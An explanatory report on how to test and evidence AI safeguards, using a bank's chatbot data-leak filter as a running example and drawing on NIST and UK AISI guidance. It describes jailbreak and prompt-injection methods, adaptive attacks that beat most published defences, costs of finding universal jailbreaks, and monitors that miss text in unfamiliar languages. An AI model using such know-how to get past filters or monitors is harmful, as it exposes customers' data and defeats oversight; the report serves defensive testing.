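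The Playbook partly fixes this. Its chapter *Manage* suggests that organisations list as residual the risks that they have accepted, transferred or subjected to "minimal mitigation". If a filter stopped only 10% of leaks, the risk would presumably stay on that list. But NIST does not define minimal mitigation, and a bank that has never tested its filter can't know whether the filter does more than that. The explanation above the suggested action is even less helpful, because it describes residual risks as those that an organisation chose to accept or transfer, which seems to exclude any risk that it chose to mitigate, however badly.

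Part of the trouble is that "mitigate" has two meanings. In Manage 1.3, mitigating a risk is one of four possible responses, along with transferring, avoiding and accepting it, so it is something an organisation decides to do. In Manage 1.4, "unmitigated" seems to describe the outcome. The bank decided to mitigate the risk by installing a filter, but its register uses the same word for making that decision and for succeeding in reducing the risk.

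This also weakens Measure 2.6, under which the organisation compares its residual risk with its tolerance. If the definition in Manage 1.4 applies there too, the bank could bring its residual risk within tolerance by editing a cell in the register. NIST surely doesn't intend that, and most readers will take "residual" in its ordinary sense, but a bank that wanted to skip the test could cite NIST's definition.

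The narrow reading most hurts those who rely on someone else's documentation, such as the bank, which is a downstream acquirer of its supplier's model. If the supplier classes the disclosure of private data as mitigated because it trained the model to refuse requests for that data, it may not tell the bank how often the training fails. The bank would then be choosing a filter without knowing how many leaks the filter will have to catch.

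### What the Playbook adds

The Playbook is more specific than the subcategories. For Measure 1.1, it has organisations define "acceptable limits for system performance" and decide what to do if the system goes beyond them. These limits are close to an acceptance threshold, although they apply to the system rather than to a safeguard and need not be set before the test. For Measure 1.2, the Playbook suggests that organisations "assess effectiveness of existing metrics and controls on a regular basis" throughout the system's life, but it lets them choose the interval. Under several subcategories, it also has them document what interval is appropriate for checking whether the system is still accurate. A bank could meet this request with any interval, even three years.

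The suggestions for Measure 2.3 would help the bank considerably. One is to measure false negatives in the context of use, which for a filter are the leaks it misses. Another is to "document differences between measurement setting and the deployment environment(s)". The bank would then have to record that its testers typed all their questions and that no one has tested the voice channel. For Measure 2.6, NIST suggests stress tests under high load and a record of the conditions in which the system has been shown to fail safely. These would probably expose a filter that fails open.

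NIST covers red-teaming under Measure 2.7. It suggests using "red-team exercises to actively test the system under adversarial or stress conditions" and "to evaluate potential mismatches between claimed and actual system performance". The bank's use of "mitigated" is a claim about system performance. NIST also proposes tracking the time to bypass, which is how long an attacker needs to get past a defence. This is more informative than recording only whether anyone got past it in the time available.

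A bank that followed all these suggestions would come close to having an evaluated control, but NIST says Playbook users can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to their use case or interests.

The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), published in 2024, applies the same subcategories to systems, such as the bank's assistant, that generate text, images or other content. The profile is voluntary, like the Playbook, and its suggested actions include red-teaming and regular checks that security measures still work.

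### Draft AI 800-1 and evidence before reliance

NIST's clearest statement on the subject is in a draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1. The draft is voluntary guidance, aimed mainly at the companies that develop the largest general-purpose models. It covers deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon. It recommends that developers "establish evidence of safeguards' effectiveness before relying on them to prevent misuse risks", so configuring a control is not enough to meet the recommendation.

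The draft also specifies how to get the evidence. The developer gives a red team a defined goal and a measure of success, and checks whether the team can reach the goal in a realistic setting. If the real goal would be too dangerous to attempt, the team works on a substitute task, which must be at least as easy, because the team might fail at a harder task even if an attacker could reach the real goal. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. The developer compares the team's skills, time and resources with those of the likely attacker, and can make the task easier to compensate for any shortfall. NIST suggests testing the model with and without its safeguards, which shows how much difference they make.

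NIST says a developer that adds safeguards in response to a risk should "consider" red-teaming again with them in place before deployment. Its recommendation is firmer once the model is in use: "periodically assess the effectiveness of misuse detection systems, including through red-teaming". As in the Playbook, NIST gives no interval for repeating the assessment.

AI 800-1 also uses residual risk in its ordinary sense, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. NIST suggests a margin of safety between the risk the developer estimates before deployment and the risk it anticipates in real use, because attackers may keep learning after the tests end. If the bank did the same, it would assume that more leaks will get through in real use than in testing, so a filter that only just met its threshold would not be good enough.

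The draft has its own weaknesses. NIST recommends that developers have evidence before relying on a safeguard, but the record it proposes for this practice is a summary of "any evidence available", and there may be none. NIST acknowledges that methods for evaluating safeguards are "nascent". It also doesn't specify how often a red team must succeed before the developer should stop a release.

AI 800-1 is not final either. The January 2025 text is the second public draft, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on it until 15 March 2025. NIST still listed it as a draft in October 2026. The bank's risk manager should probably adopt its rule about having evidence before relying on a safeguard, but could not cite the rule as settled NIST guidance.

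### Is the flexibility justified?

NIST deliberately made the framework loose. Its *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as "use-case agnostic" and meant to give flexibility to organisations of every size and sector. There are strong reasons for this. A filter that misses one leak in a hundred may be acceptable in an assistant that recommends films but unacceptable in one that handles medical records. Tolerance for risk also depends on the law, industry practice and an organisation's own values, and a standards institute is poorly placed to decide those for everyone. A five-person firm that had to run a full red-team exercise for every safeguard might ignore the framework.

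In its comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) asked for technical guidance where it exists and for practices without such guidance to be labeled "aspirational". It is hard to require proof that a safeguard works when there is no agreed way to obtain it. Fixed tests may also become outdated. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, that supports a shift to continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. Regular assessment fits that approach better than a one-time test.

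However, an organisation can use this flexibility to avoid finding out whether its safeguards work. It can select the subcategories about documentation, leave out Measure 1.2, follow none of the Playbook's suggestions on red-teaming and still truthfully say that it uses the NIST framework. Customers and regulators will probably assume it has done more. That assumption matters because some state laws refer to the framework.

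In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor argues that powerful systems need consistent verification against public safety benchmarks, which goes much further than recording a status. Taylor, who set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, also argues that the capacity to check AI is falling behind what AI can do. Public benchmarks would make claims comparable, which the AI RMF does not do. They would be less useful for the bank's filter, whose performance depends on the bank's own records and customers.

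The arguments for flexibility mostly concern how good a safeguard has to be and how to test it, and they don't justify letting an organisation omit whether it has tested the safeguard at all. NIST could let the bank choose its own threshold, method and interval but ask it to record them next to the result, or to write "not tested" if there is none. SP 800-53A already works roughly like this, since the organisation sets the values and the assessor checks against them. A small firm could fill in those fields in a few minutes, and if it had to write "not tested", it would at least no longer be telling its board that the risk is under control.

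NIST has yet to show how well the flexible approach works, and the AI RMF was an untested control when it came out, by the standard applied to the bank's filter. *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a short chapter of the framework, leaves evaluations of effectiveness to future work and encourages users to evaluate periodically whether the framework has helped them.

### Where the guidance stands in December 2026

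NIST is revising the AI RMF and will update the Playbook afterwards. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions might affect who takes part in assessments, since the Playbook refers to demographically diverse teams, but they would not change what evidence a control needs. Until the revision appears, the 2023 text is the one to use.

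A planned companion for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, may be stricter. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note dated 7 April, gives examples of features that can make AI systems more trustworthy. One example is an AI agent that responds to cyberattacks and has guardrails that are "tested, evaluated, validated, and verified". Another is a monitoring system that watches for changes taking it outside "verified regions of validity", the conditions in which someone has checked that it works. Both are close to a verified control, which must have passed in the setting where it is now in use, but the note does not specify what a guardrail would have to pass.

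NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 security controls to particular kinds of AI. In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the first one, on predictive AI. One of its two use cases is screening job applicants. The proposed controls include output filtering (SI-15), penetration testing (CA-8) and fail-safe procedures (SI-17), all of which would matter to the bank. The proposed entry for each control gives its place in the AI life cycle, any assumptions, the adaptations for AI and the attack it addresses, but has no field for a test result or an acceptance threshold. NIST assumes that organisations using the overlays have already implemented the standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. It also assumes that they have a process for assessing controls, so the test result would belong in the assessor's report.

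The bank's assistant would come under a later overlay, on generative AI. NIST planned to publish drafts of the introductory volume and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October and lists no draft later than the January outline.

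Other NIST work is moving faster. NIST took comments until 6 October on the TEVV-Athlon, a framework for evaluating AI systems. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. The catalogue could help the bank's testers decide what to try, but listing a mitigation doesn't show that it works. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November, announces a draft on measuring uplift, which usually means how much more people can do with an AI system than without it.

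The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal departments and agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually take "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability, but in these documents the term also covers ordinary systems such as a bank's chatbot. NIST renamed the overlays project from COSAiS to COSIS but did not change its earlier publications, so the bank's risk manager will find the 2023 framework under "AI" and most new guidance under "SI".

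## Red-teaming and other tests, and which control each can verify

NIST lets each organisation choose its own tests. A good way to choose is to ask how the control could fail, because a control that doesn't work will still pass a test that never creates the conditions for failure. Red-teaming, the test most people associate with AI, suits the bank's filter because an attacker may try to get around it, but it is a poor test of many other controls.

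Suppose the bank has four more controls. It limits the assistant's database access to the logged-in customer's records. Staff read the assistant's replies to complaints before the app sends them. A written plan covers what to do after a leak. The filter sometimes blocks harmless replies, so the bank has tuned it so that these mistakes should affect different groups of customers at similar rates.

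| Control | How it could fail | Suitable evidence | What red-teaming alone would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and refusals | Someone finds wording that gets a leak through | Red-teaming, plus planted leaks of the ordinary kind | Leaks that happen when nobody is attacking |
| Access limits | A permission is wider than anyone intended | Inspection and penetration testing | Permissions that the team never tried to use |
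| Human review | Reviewers overlook a bad reply, or approve from habit | Trials with planted errors | How many bad replies reviewers miss on a normal day |
| Incident response | Staff notice late, or nobody knows who can shut the assistant down | Drills | Everything that happens after an attack succeeds |
| Bias controls | The filter makes more mistakes for one group | Statistical comparison of groups | A difference in rates, which no single reply can reveal |

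### Why four of these controls need other tests

A refusal is a reply in which the model itself declines a request, as its developer trained it to. A jailbreak is an input written to get around refusals or filters. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which describes a framework for red-teaming AI agents, treats resistance to jailbreaks as a statistical question. Testers run many attacks and record how often, and under which kinds of attack, the model produces something it should refuse. They check the layers around the model for specific flaws instead.

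The database limit belongs to those outer layers, and a red team that only talks to the assistant can't verify it. If testers ask for a stranger's balance and the assistant declines, they still don't know whether the database would have released the figure. SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication, gives the example of an agent that passed tests for malicious instructions and then returned classified files to unauthorised users, because nobody had tested whether the retrieval system enforced its permissions. The bank's testers should use the assistant's credentials to query the database directly. They should also inspect the full list of permissions, because an attack tries only a few of them. SC Media adds that the log-in system needs its own test first, because restricting customers to their own records doesn't work if the bank has misidentified the customer.

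Human reviewers need a different kind of test. Over a month, the bank could add 100 replies containing an invented customer's data to a queue of several thousand, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the reviewers catch 70, they miss roughly 30% of leaks like those. The planted replies should resemble real leaks, including harder cases with no account number, and should be rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them. A red team would provide little information about the reviewers' miss rate, because the filter would stop many of its attacks before a reviewer saw them, and the rest would probably look stranger than accidental leaks.

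A test of incident response has to cover what happens after the attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer that promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. The paper recommends that developers run drills before deployment so that they can be confident of meeting such a deadline. The bank could report a realistic fake leak on a Friday evening and record how long staff take to notice it, decide what to do, switch off the assistant and work out which customers to tell. An unannounced red-team exercise could also serve as a drill, but only if somebody times the response.

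Bias in a filter shows up as a difference in error rates between groups. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 40 of 2,000 harmless replies to customers writing in their first language, and 100 of 2,000 to customers writing in their second. Each of the 140 blocked replies might look like an ordinary mistake, and the bank would see the problem only by comparing the two rates, 2% and 5%. A red team might find a shocking example, but it picks cases that seem likely to fail, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often the filter fails for either group.

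Even specialists in severe risks leave this gap in their evaluations. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations largely focus on model-level safeguards. They don't cover the whole set, which includes access controls and monitoring after release.

### Testing the model and testing the whole system

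The bank's supplier may publish test results for its model, but customers use the model together with the bank's instructions, the filter, the database limit and any action the app takes against suspicious accounts. Results for the model alone could understate the safety of that whole system, because the other layers may catch what the model lets through, or overstate it, if the bank's instructions or data cause the model to fail in ways the supplier never tested.

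The two kinds of result can look very different. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model refused 59% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests. Yet *AI Security Leaderboard*, by Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI (2026), found no universal jailbreak for the model in cyber or any other area tested. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one area. The researchers reached the models through the companies' own interfaces, and so through any filters the companies run there. The attacks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI's other layers may well account for part of the gap.

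According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, testing layers one at a time locates weak components earlier and more precisely. Testing them together gives a better picture of realistic use and can reveal faults between components that each work in isolation. For example, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, notes that a capable model may understand a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not. The bank's assistant could therefore leak data in Polish if the filter doesn't understand Polish, even if both work well in isolation.

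Outside testers need more access than a customer's account gives them to do both kinds of test. OpenAI let the institute (AISI) switch off selected safeguards during its tests and supplied versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. With the same access, the bank's testers could see how many leaks the assistant drafts with no filter, how many the filter stops, and how many the complete app lets through.

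Some safeguards are also awkward to include in a combined test. If the app locks an account after three suspicious questions, testers will spend most of the week opening new accounts. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead telling testers when the system would have banned them and adding a time penalty to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines the penalty.

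The result applies only to the configuration that the team tested. GovAI recommends that developers report on each major deployment configuration separately, because they may offer the same model with different safeguards to different users. The bank's text chat and voice services are separate configurations, even though the same assistant answers in both.

### The AI Security Institute's five steps

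UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) describes how a developer can assemble this evidence and decide whether it is enough. It summarises a longer paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, whose template turns the principles into questions for developers to answer in writing. Both are for companies that build the most advanced models and want to prevent deliberate misuse, but the bank could use the same steps for its filter.

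1. State the requirements. The developer writes down what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming. It can start from a usage policy and turn a rule for users into a requirement for safeguards. The bank's rule that customers may not obtain each other's data becomes "the safeguards must prevent customers from obtaining each other's data".
2. Establish a safeguards plan. The developer lists and describes every safeguard it intends to use. AISI sorts them into system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful output; access safeguards, which keep attackers out altogether; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. The bank would list its filter, its log-in checks and its process for updating the filter after a leak. Developers need not show commercially sensitive details to everyone involved.
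3. Document the evidence of sufficiency. The developer records the results of red-teaming, tests on existing sets of attacks, automated attacks and anything else that bears on the requirement. AISI considers third parties an important part of this step, either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.
4. Plan regular assessment. The developer writes down how it will keep checking that the safeguards meet the requirement, since people go on finding new jailbreaks after release. It should also improve its methods as better ones appear.
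5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The developer combines everything into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirement now and will continue to do so. AISI sees value in letting relevant third parties criticise the justification and in publishing a version, redacted if necessary.

The order is sensible because the developer sets its requirement before gathering the evidence. But the first step's "must prevent" is absolute, and AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so no system would meet the requirement if it were read literally. The bank would need to replace "must prevent" with a number, its acceptance threshold.

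Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, apply all five steps to an imaginary AI assistant and do supply a number. The assistant's developer must keep the expected harm from misuse below a set level. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each member of a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours that the tester spent evading safeguards. Each reply scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means it was as helpful as a reply from the same model without safeguards. The developer then feeds the curves into a model that estimates how much harm attackers would do.

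In the example, the developer hires testers with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for succeeding and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. As in NIST's draft AI 800-1, they must be at least as well informed as a real attacker, and have at least the same resources. The attacker here is a novice with less than $30,000. Apart from routine patching, the developer may not train its safeguards on the testers' attacks, because the safeguards might then stop only this red team.

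### What a red-team report has to contain

A sentence such as "an external red team tested the filter and found no critical issues" is nearly useless as evidence, because nobody can tell what the team tried. For the bank's filter, a usable report would contain entries like these:

1. Requirement tested: no more than 1 in 100 drafted disclosures reaches a customer in text chat.
2. Adversary assumed: a customer with an ordinary account, no inside knowledge and a week to spare.
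3. Testers: four people, two of whom attack language models professionally. They had ordinary accounts and the filter's written rules, and each spent 40 hours.
4. Version and settings: the versions of the model and the filter, the instructions given to the assistant, the filter's mode and time limit, the channel, and the dates.
5. Grading: two people judged each reply separately. A reply counted as a failure if it revealed anything about another identifiable customer.
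6. Failures: all 23 replies that leaked data, including 4 of a kind that the filter's rules don't mention, with the number of attempts behind them.
7. Retest: after the engineers changed the filter, the team repeated the 23 attacks and spent another 40 hours on new ones. Two of the new ones worked.

The bank could describe the adversary using terms from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), NIST's November draft taxonomy, which builds on its earlier AI 100-2 series. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also covers ways to limit attacks and their consequences, and includes a glossary. Shared terms would help a reader compare two reports, since a phrase like "limited knowledge" can otherwise mean different things in each. The bank would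 still have to decide which attackers it is worried about.

The red-teamer's skill can greatly change the result of a test. Timm and colleagues assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. They made 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the expert's (77%). Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. A report that left out how the attacks were chosen could make the same safeguards look fairly strong or very weak.

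Settings matter for a similar reason. Models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning levels, which make them work through a problem more before answering, so Timm and colleagues list the level at which they ran each model. If the bank tests its assistant at a high level and then lowers it to save money, it will have tested a system that customers no longer use.

Grading can decide a test's outcome. With thousands of replies to judge, testers usually rely on other AI models, which make mistakes. Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against human labels on 600 attempts. The graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless replies, but they missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If they missed the same share for every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to be graded as successful on 75%, the threshold for counting as universal. This estimate is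 rough because the miss rate surely varies, but it suggests that the test undercounts universal jailbreaks.

There are other ways to make grading more reliable. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an independent panel of several judges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a developer's test of its own safeguards, compared each reply with what the model produced without safeguards, and counted an attack as successful if the reply earned at least half as many points. Such a comparison stops testers from counting a vague or useless answer as a leak. The bank would need a stricter rule, though, because half an account number plus a surname may be enough to do harm.

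The report should list every failure of the safeguard, because the bank can't tell a rare fault from a common one if the team reports only its three best attacks. It should also include the unsuccessful attempts, or at least their number, because 23 leaks in 50 attempts call for a different decision than 23 in 50,000.

A retest needs both old and new attacks. Repeating the old ones shows whether the fix works on the cases that prompted it, and new ones show whether the engineers fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked some wordings. OpenAI reports using both for GPT-6 Astra. A fix for one weakness may leave others in place. In tests by Timm and colleagues, the expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas tested, the number was similar or higher on Grok 4.5.

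### Why fixed test sets make safeguards look stronger

The cheapest way to test a filter is to run a fixed set of prewritten attacks and report the share it blocks. The score is repeatable and lets the bank compare two filters, but it usually overstates how well a filter will do against a determined attacker.

One reason is that the filter's developers may have seen the attacks. Timm and colleagues adapted public attacks instead of copying them because companies patch the exact versions that circulate widely. Another is that attackers adapt when the filter blocks them, while the items in a test set stay the same whatever the filter blocks. An attacker also needs only one attack that works. A filter that blocks 990 of 1,000 attacks scores 99%, but an attacker who finds one of the other ten can keep using it until the bank notices.

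*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how large the error can be. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences for language models. Some defences aimed to stop jailbreaks, and others aimed to stop prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and adapted it. They used three kinds of automated attack that improve by trial and error, as well as an online competition with more than 500 human participants. They then checked by hand that the successful attacks had not merely fooled the scoring.

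The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The researchers tested two of the defences with both fixed attacks from a standard benchmark and an adaptive search. Success rates were as low as 1% with the fixed attacks and above 95% with the adaptive search. People also beat both defences, with 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. The defences were the same in both tests, so nearly all of their apparent robustness came from the choice of attacks.

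The study shows that a defence can score near zero on a fixed set and still fail almost totally, so the bank shouldn't call its filter verified against attackers on such a score alone. It doesn't show that every safeguard in use would fail as badly. The researchers tested each defence by itself, whereas a deployed system usually has several layers and may ban people who keep attacking it. They also gave their attackers generous computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much computing power that would take. They warn against comparing the 12 results, because they followed each original paper's test procedure.

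Fixed sets remain useful for other purposes. Failing against well-known attacks is enough to show that a filter doesn't work, and the bank can test for this in an afternoon. Fixed sets also allow paired tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, explains that its previous version gave a model harmful requests in plain form and then again with known jailbreak techniques applied. Two models may do equally well on the plain requests but very differently on the disguised ones, so the benchmark treats ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties. A supplier that reports only ordinary safety has not shown how well its model resists jailbreaks.

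The FAR.AI tests are a large and careful example of fixed testing. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the target, because running them across all combinations would have cost too much. They found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but they warn that this does not guarantee security. The warning was justified, since AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The same article mentions an alleged narrow jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which led the US government to shut down access to the model days after its launch. The FAR.AI tests did not count such narrow jailbreaks.

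### When every attack fails

The result of adaptive testing, like that of penetration testing, depends on the team and how much time it had. Failed attacks, however many, can't prove that no attack would succeed.

The usual reply is that the bank doesn't need that proof, only to know how hard the filter is to beat, and testers' effort measures that. A filter that testers beat in ten minutes and one that withstands 160 hours of skilled work are both imperfect, but they should have different entries in the register. This is why Clymer and colleagues plot requests fulfilled against hours spent.

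AISI's figures show that the measurement can distinguish between systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that AISI tested for biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

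The same measurement also shows where safeguards are weak. In a talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of AISI reports that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds this kind of gap within a single model, so a developer that quoted only the longer time would make the model's other safeguards look stronger than they are. Davies also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. These figures date from December 2025, and AISI's list of publications showed no second edition of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as of late October 2026.

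Effort can also be expressed as money. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the models where they found none, they calculate a lower bound, which is the least that an attacker using their method would probably have to spend. (How to calculate such bounds, and how many attempts they need, is a question of sample size.)

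Still, measurements of effort in hours or dollars are less reliable than they look, because they depend on the attack method, and methods improve. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours that a human expert needed in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to the effort an attack takes now. The lower bound in dollars has the same problem, since it holds only for attackers who search the way Timm and colleagues did.

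Effort also measures how hard the first success is. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, the next attacker can copy it in a minute, however long it took to find. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having the red team keep searching after release, including on social media and black markets, and by requiring the developer to respond before the risk exceeds its limit. That works best when an attacker needs weeks of help from the assistant to do serious harm. They concede that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough. This is a problem for the bank, because a single reply can disclose a customer's salary and a later fix can't undo the disclosure.

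The number of attackers also matters. The bank may have paid for 160 hours of testing, but if 100,000 customers each spend one minute trying to trick the assistant, they will put in more than 1,600 hours. Most will be less skilled than the testers, but they will also try things that four professionals would never think of, in languages the professionals don't speak.

Finally, hours of attack don't measure how often the app leaks data by accident, such as when a customer asks an ordinary question and receives somebody else's balance. To measure that, the bank has to run large numbers of ordinary conversations and planted leaks through the whole app and count how many leaks get through.

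## How much testing is enough, and what the result does to the risk estimate

Suppose the bank's testers make 300 attempts to extract another customer's data from the app, and the safeguards stop every one. The observed failure rate is 0%, but the true rate is almost certainly higher. Safeguards that fail once in 1,000 attempts would still stop all 300 about 74% of the time. The bank therefore needs to know the highest true failure rate at which a clean result would not be surprising.

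### What a clean test shows

Let the failure rate p be the chance that an attempt gets another customer's data past the safeguards. If the attempts are independent, the safeguards stop all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance of stopping all 300 attempts is about one in five million, so the bank can rule that rate out. At 1%, the chance is just under 5%.

A common convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains:

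p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 300 attempts to defeat a safeguard fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 0.99%, or about 1%. For n failed attempts, the bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so p is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases.

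The bound means that a safeguard with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce a test result this clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the filter's true failure rate is below 1%. To calculate that chance, the bank would also need to state what it believed about the filter before the test.

If the testers do extract some data, the bank uses the same reasoning to find the upper bound, which is the failure rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. Three failures in 300 attempts give an observed rate of 1% and an upper bound of about 2.6%.

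| Failures | Upper bound if the test had 300 attempts | Attempts needed to show a rate of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

Showing a lower failure rate takes much more work. To get the bound down to 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If a person spends five minutes making and grading each attempt, that takes 250 hours, compared with 25 for the test of 300 attempts.

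A small test can also reject a good filter. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half of what the bank will accept, the filter has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure. With 773 attempts and up to three failures allowed, its chance of passing rises to 46%. For a filter to pass reliably, either the test must be longer or the filter must be much better than the bank's threshold.

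### What breaks the simple bound

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts are 30 questions asked ten times each, and the filter always treats the same question the same way, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so repetition usually adds some information, but far less than 300 different questions would.

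The test attempts must also be a random sample of the attempts whose success rate the bank wants to estimate. Red-team attempts aren't a random sample of real use, because testers choose them for their chance of succeeding. Suppose 90% of real attempts are clumsy and succeed 0.1% of the time, and the other 10% are skilled and succeed 20% of the time. The overall success rate is about 2.1%. Testing only clumsy attempts would give an estimate of about 0.1%, and testing only skilled ones would give about 20%. Running more trials of the same kind wouldn't bring either estimate closer to 2.1%.

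The bank could sample real questions from its logs, but last month's questions don't show what customers will try once someone posts a working attack online. The bank should probably report one rate for ordinary use and another for skilled attacks. It can then combine the two using a stated assumption about how common skilled attacks are, which readers can change.

A safeguard with a low failure rate per attempt can also have a high failure rate per attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the bank would need a failure rate of about 0.05% per attempt, and showing this would take nearly 6,000 trials without a failure. Limiting the number of attempts may take less work. If the app locks an account after three suspicious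 questions, the attacker's chance falls to about 3%, at least until they open another account.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who repeats a wording that the filter always blocks gains nothing, while one who learns from each refusal may have a better than 63% chance of success. The calculation still shows why a threshold has to specify whether it applies to an attempt, a customer or a year.

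Grading errors also affect the result. Suppose a test with no recorded failures would limit the failure rate to 1% if the grader caught every disclosure. If the grader, a person or an AI model that decides whether a reply disclosed anything, catches only 80% of disclosures, the limit rises to 1.25% (1% divided by 0.8). The automated graders in FAR.AI's tests missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, and a grader with that miss rate would raise the limit to about 1.3%.

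The 80% is an estimate. If the bank got it by testing the grader on 50 known disclosures, the true figure could plausibly be 70%, and the bound would be 1.4%. That correction is modest, but the error matters much more if the grader systematically misses one kind of disclosure, such as a sentence that identifies somebody without naming them, because the test would then provide no evidence about that kind.

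### Why layers need a combined test

Suppose the bank adds a second output filter, and each filter misses 10% of disclosures. If their failures are independent, the two together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they fail on exactly the same replies, the two together still miss 10%. Testing each filter separately cannot show whether the combined miss rate is 1%, 10% or something in between.

The share of disclosures that gets past both filters is the share the first one misses multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. The bank can measure this directly by sending 1,000 planted disclosures through the first filter, then sending the 100 or so that it misses through the second. If ten get through, the failures look independent. If 60 get through, the combined miss rate is 6%.

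Two filters are unlikely to fail independently when both are language models, particularly if they come from the same supplier or were trained on similar examples. A disclosure unusual enough to get past one may well get past the other. The bank should expect more benefit from adding a different kind of control, such as the limit on database access, but it still has to test the combination. Testers can't do that with a planted disclosure, because the limit acts before the assistant drafts anything. They have to start with a question and check what the app returns.

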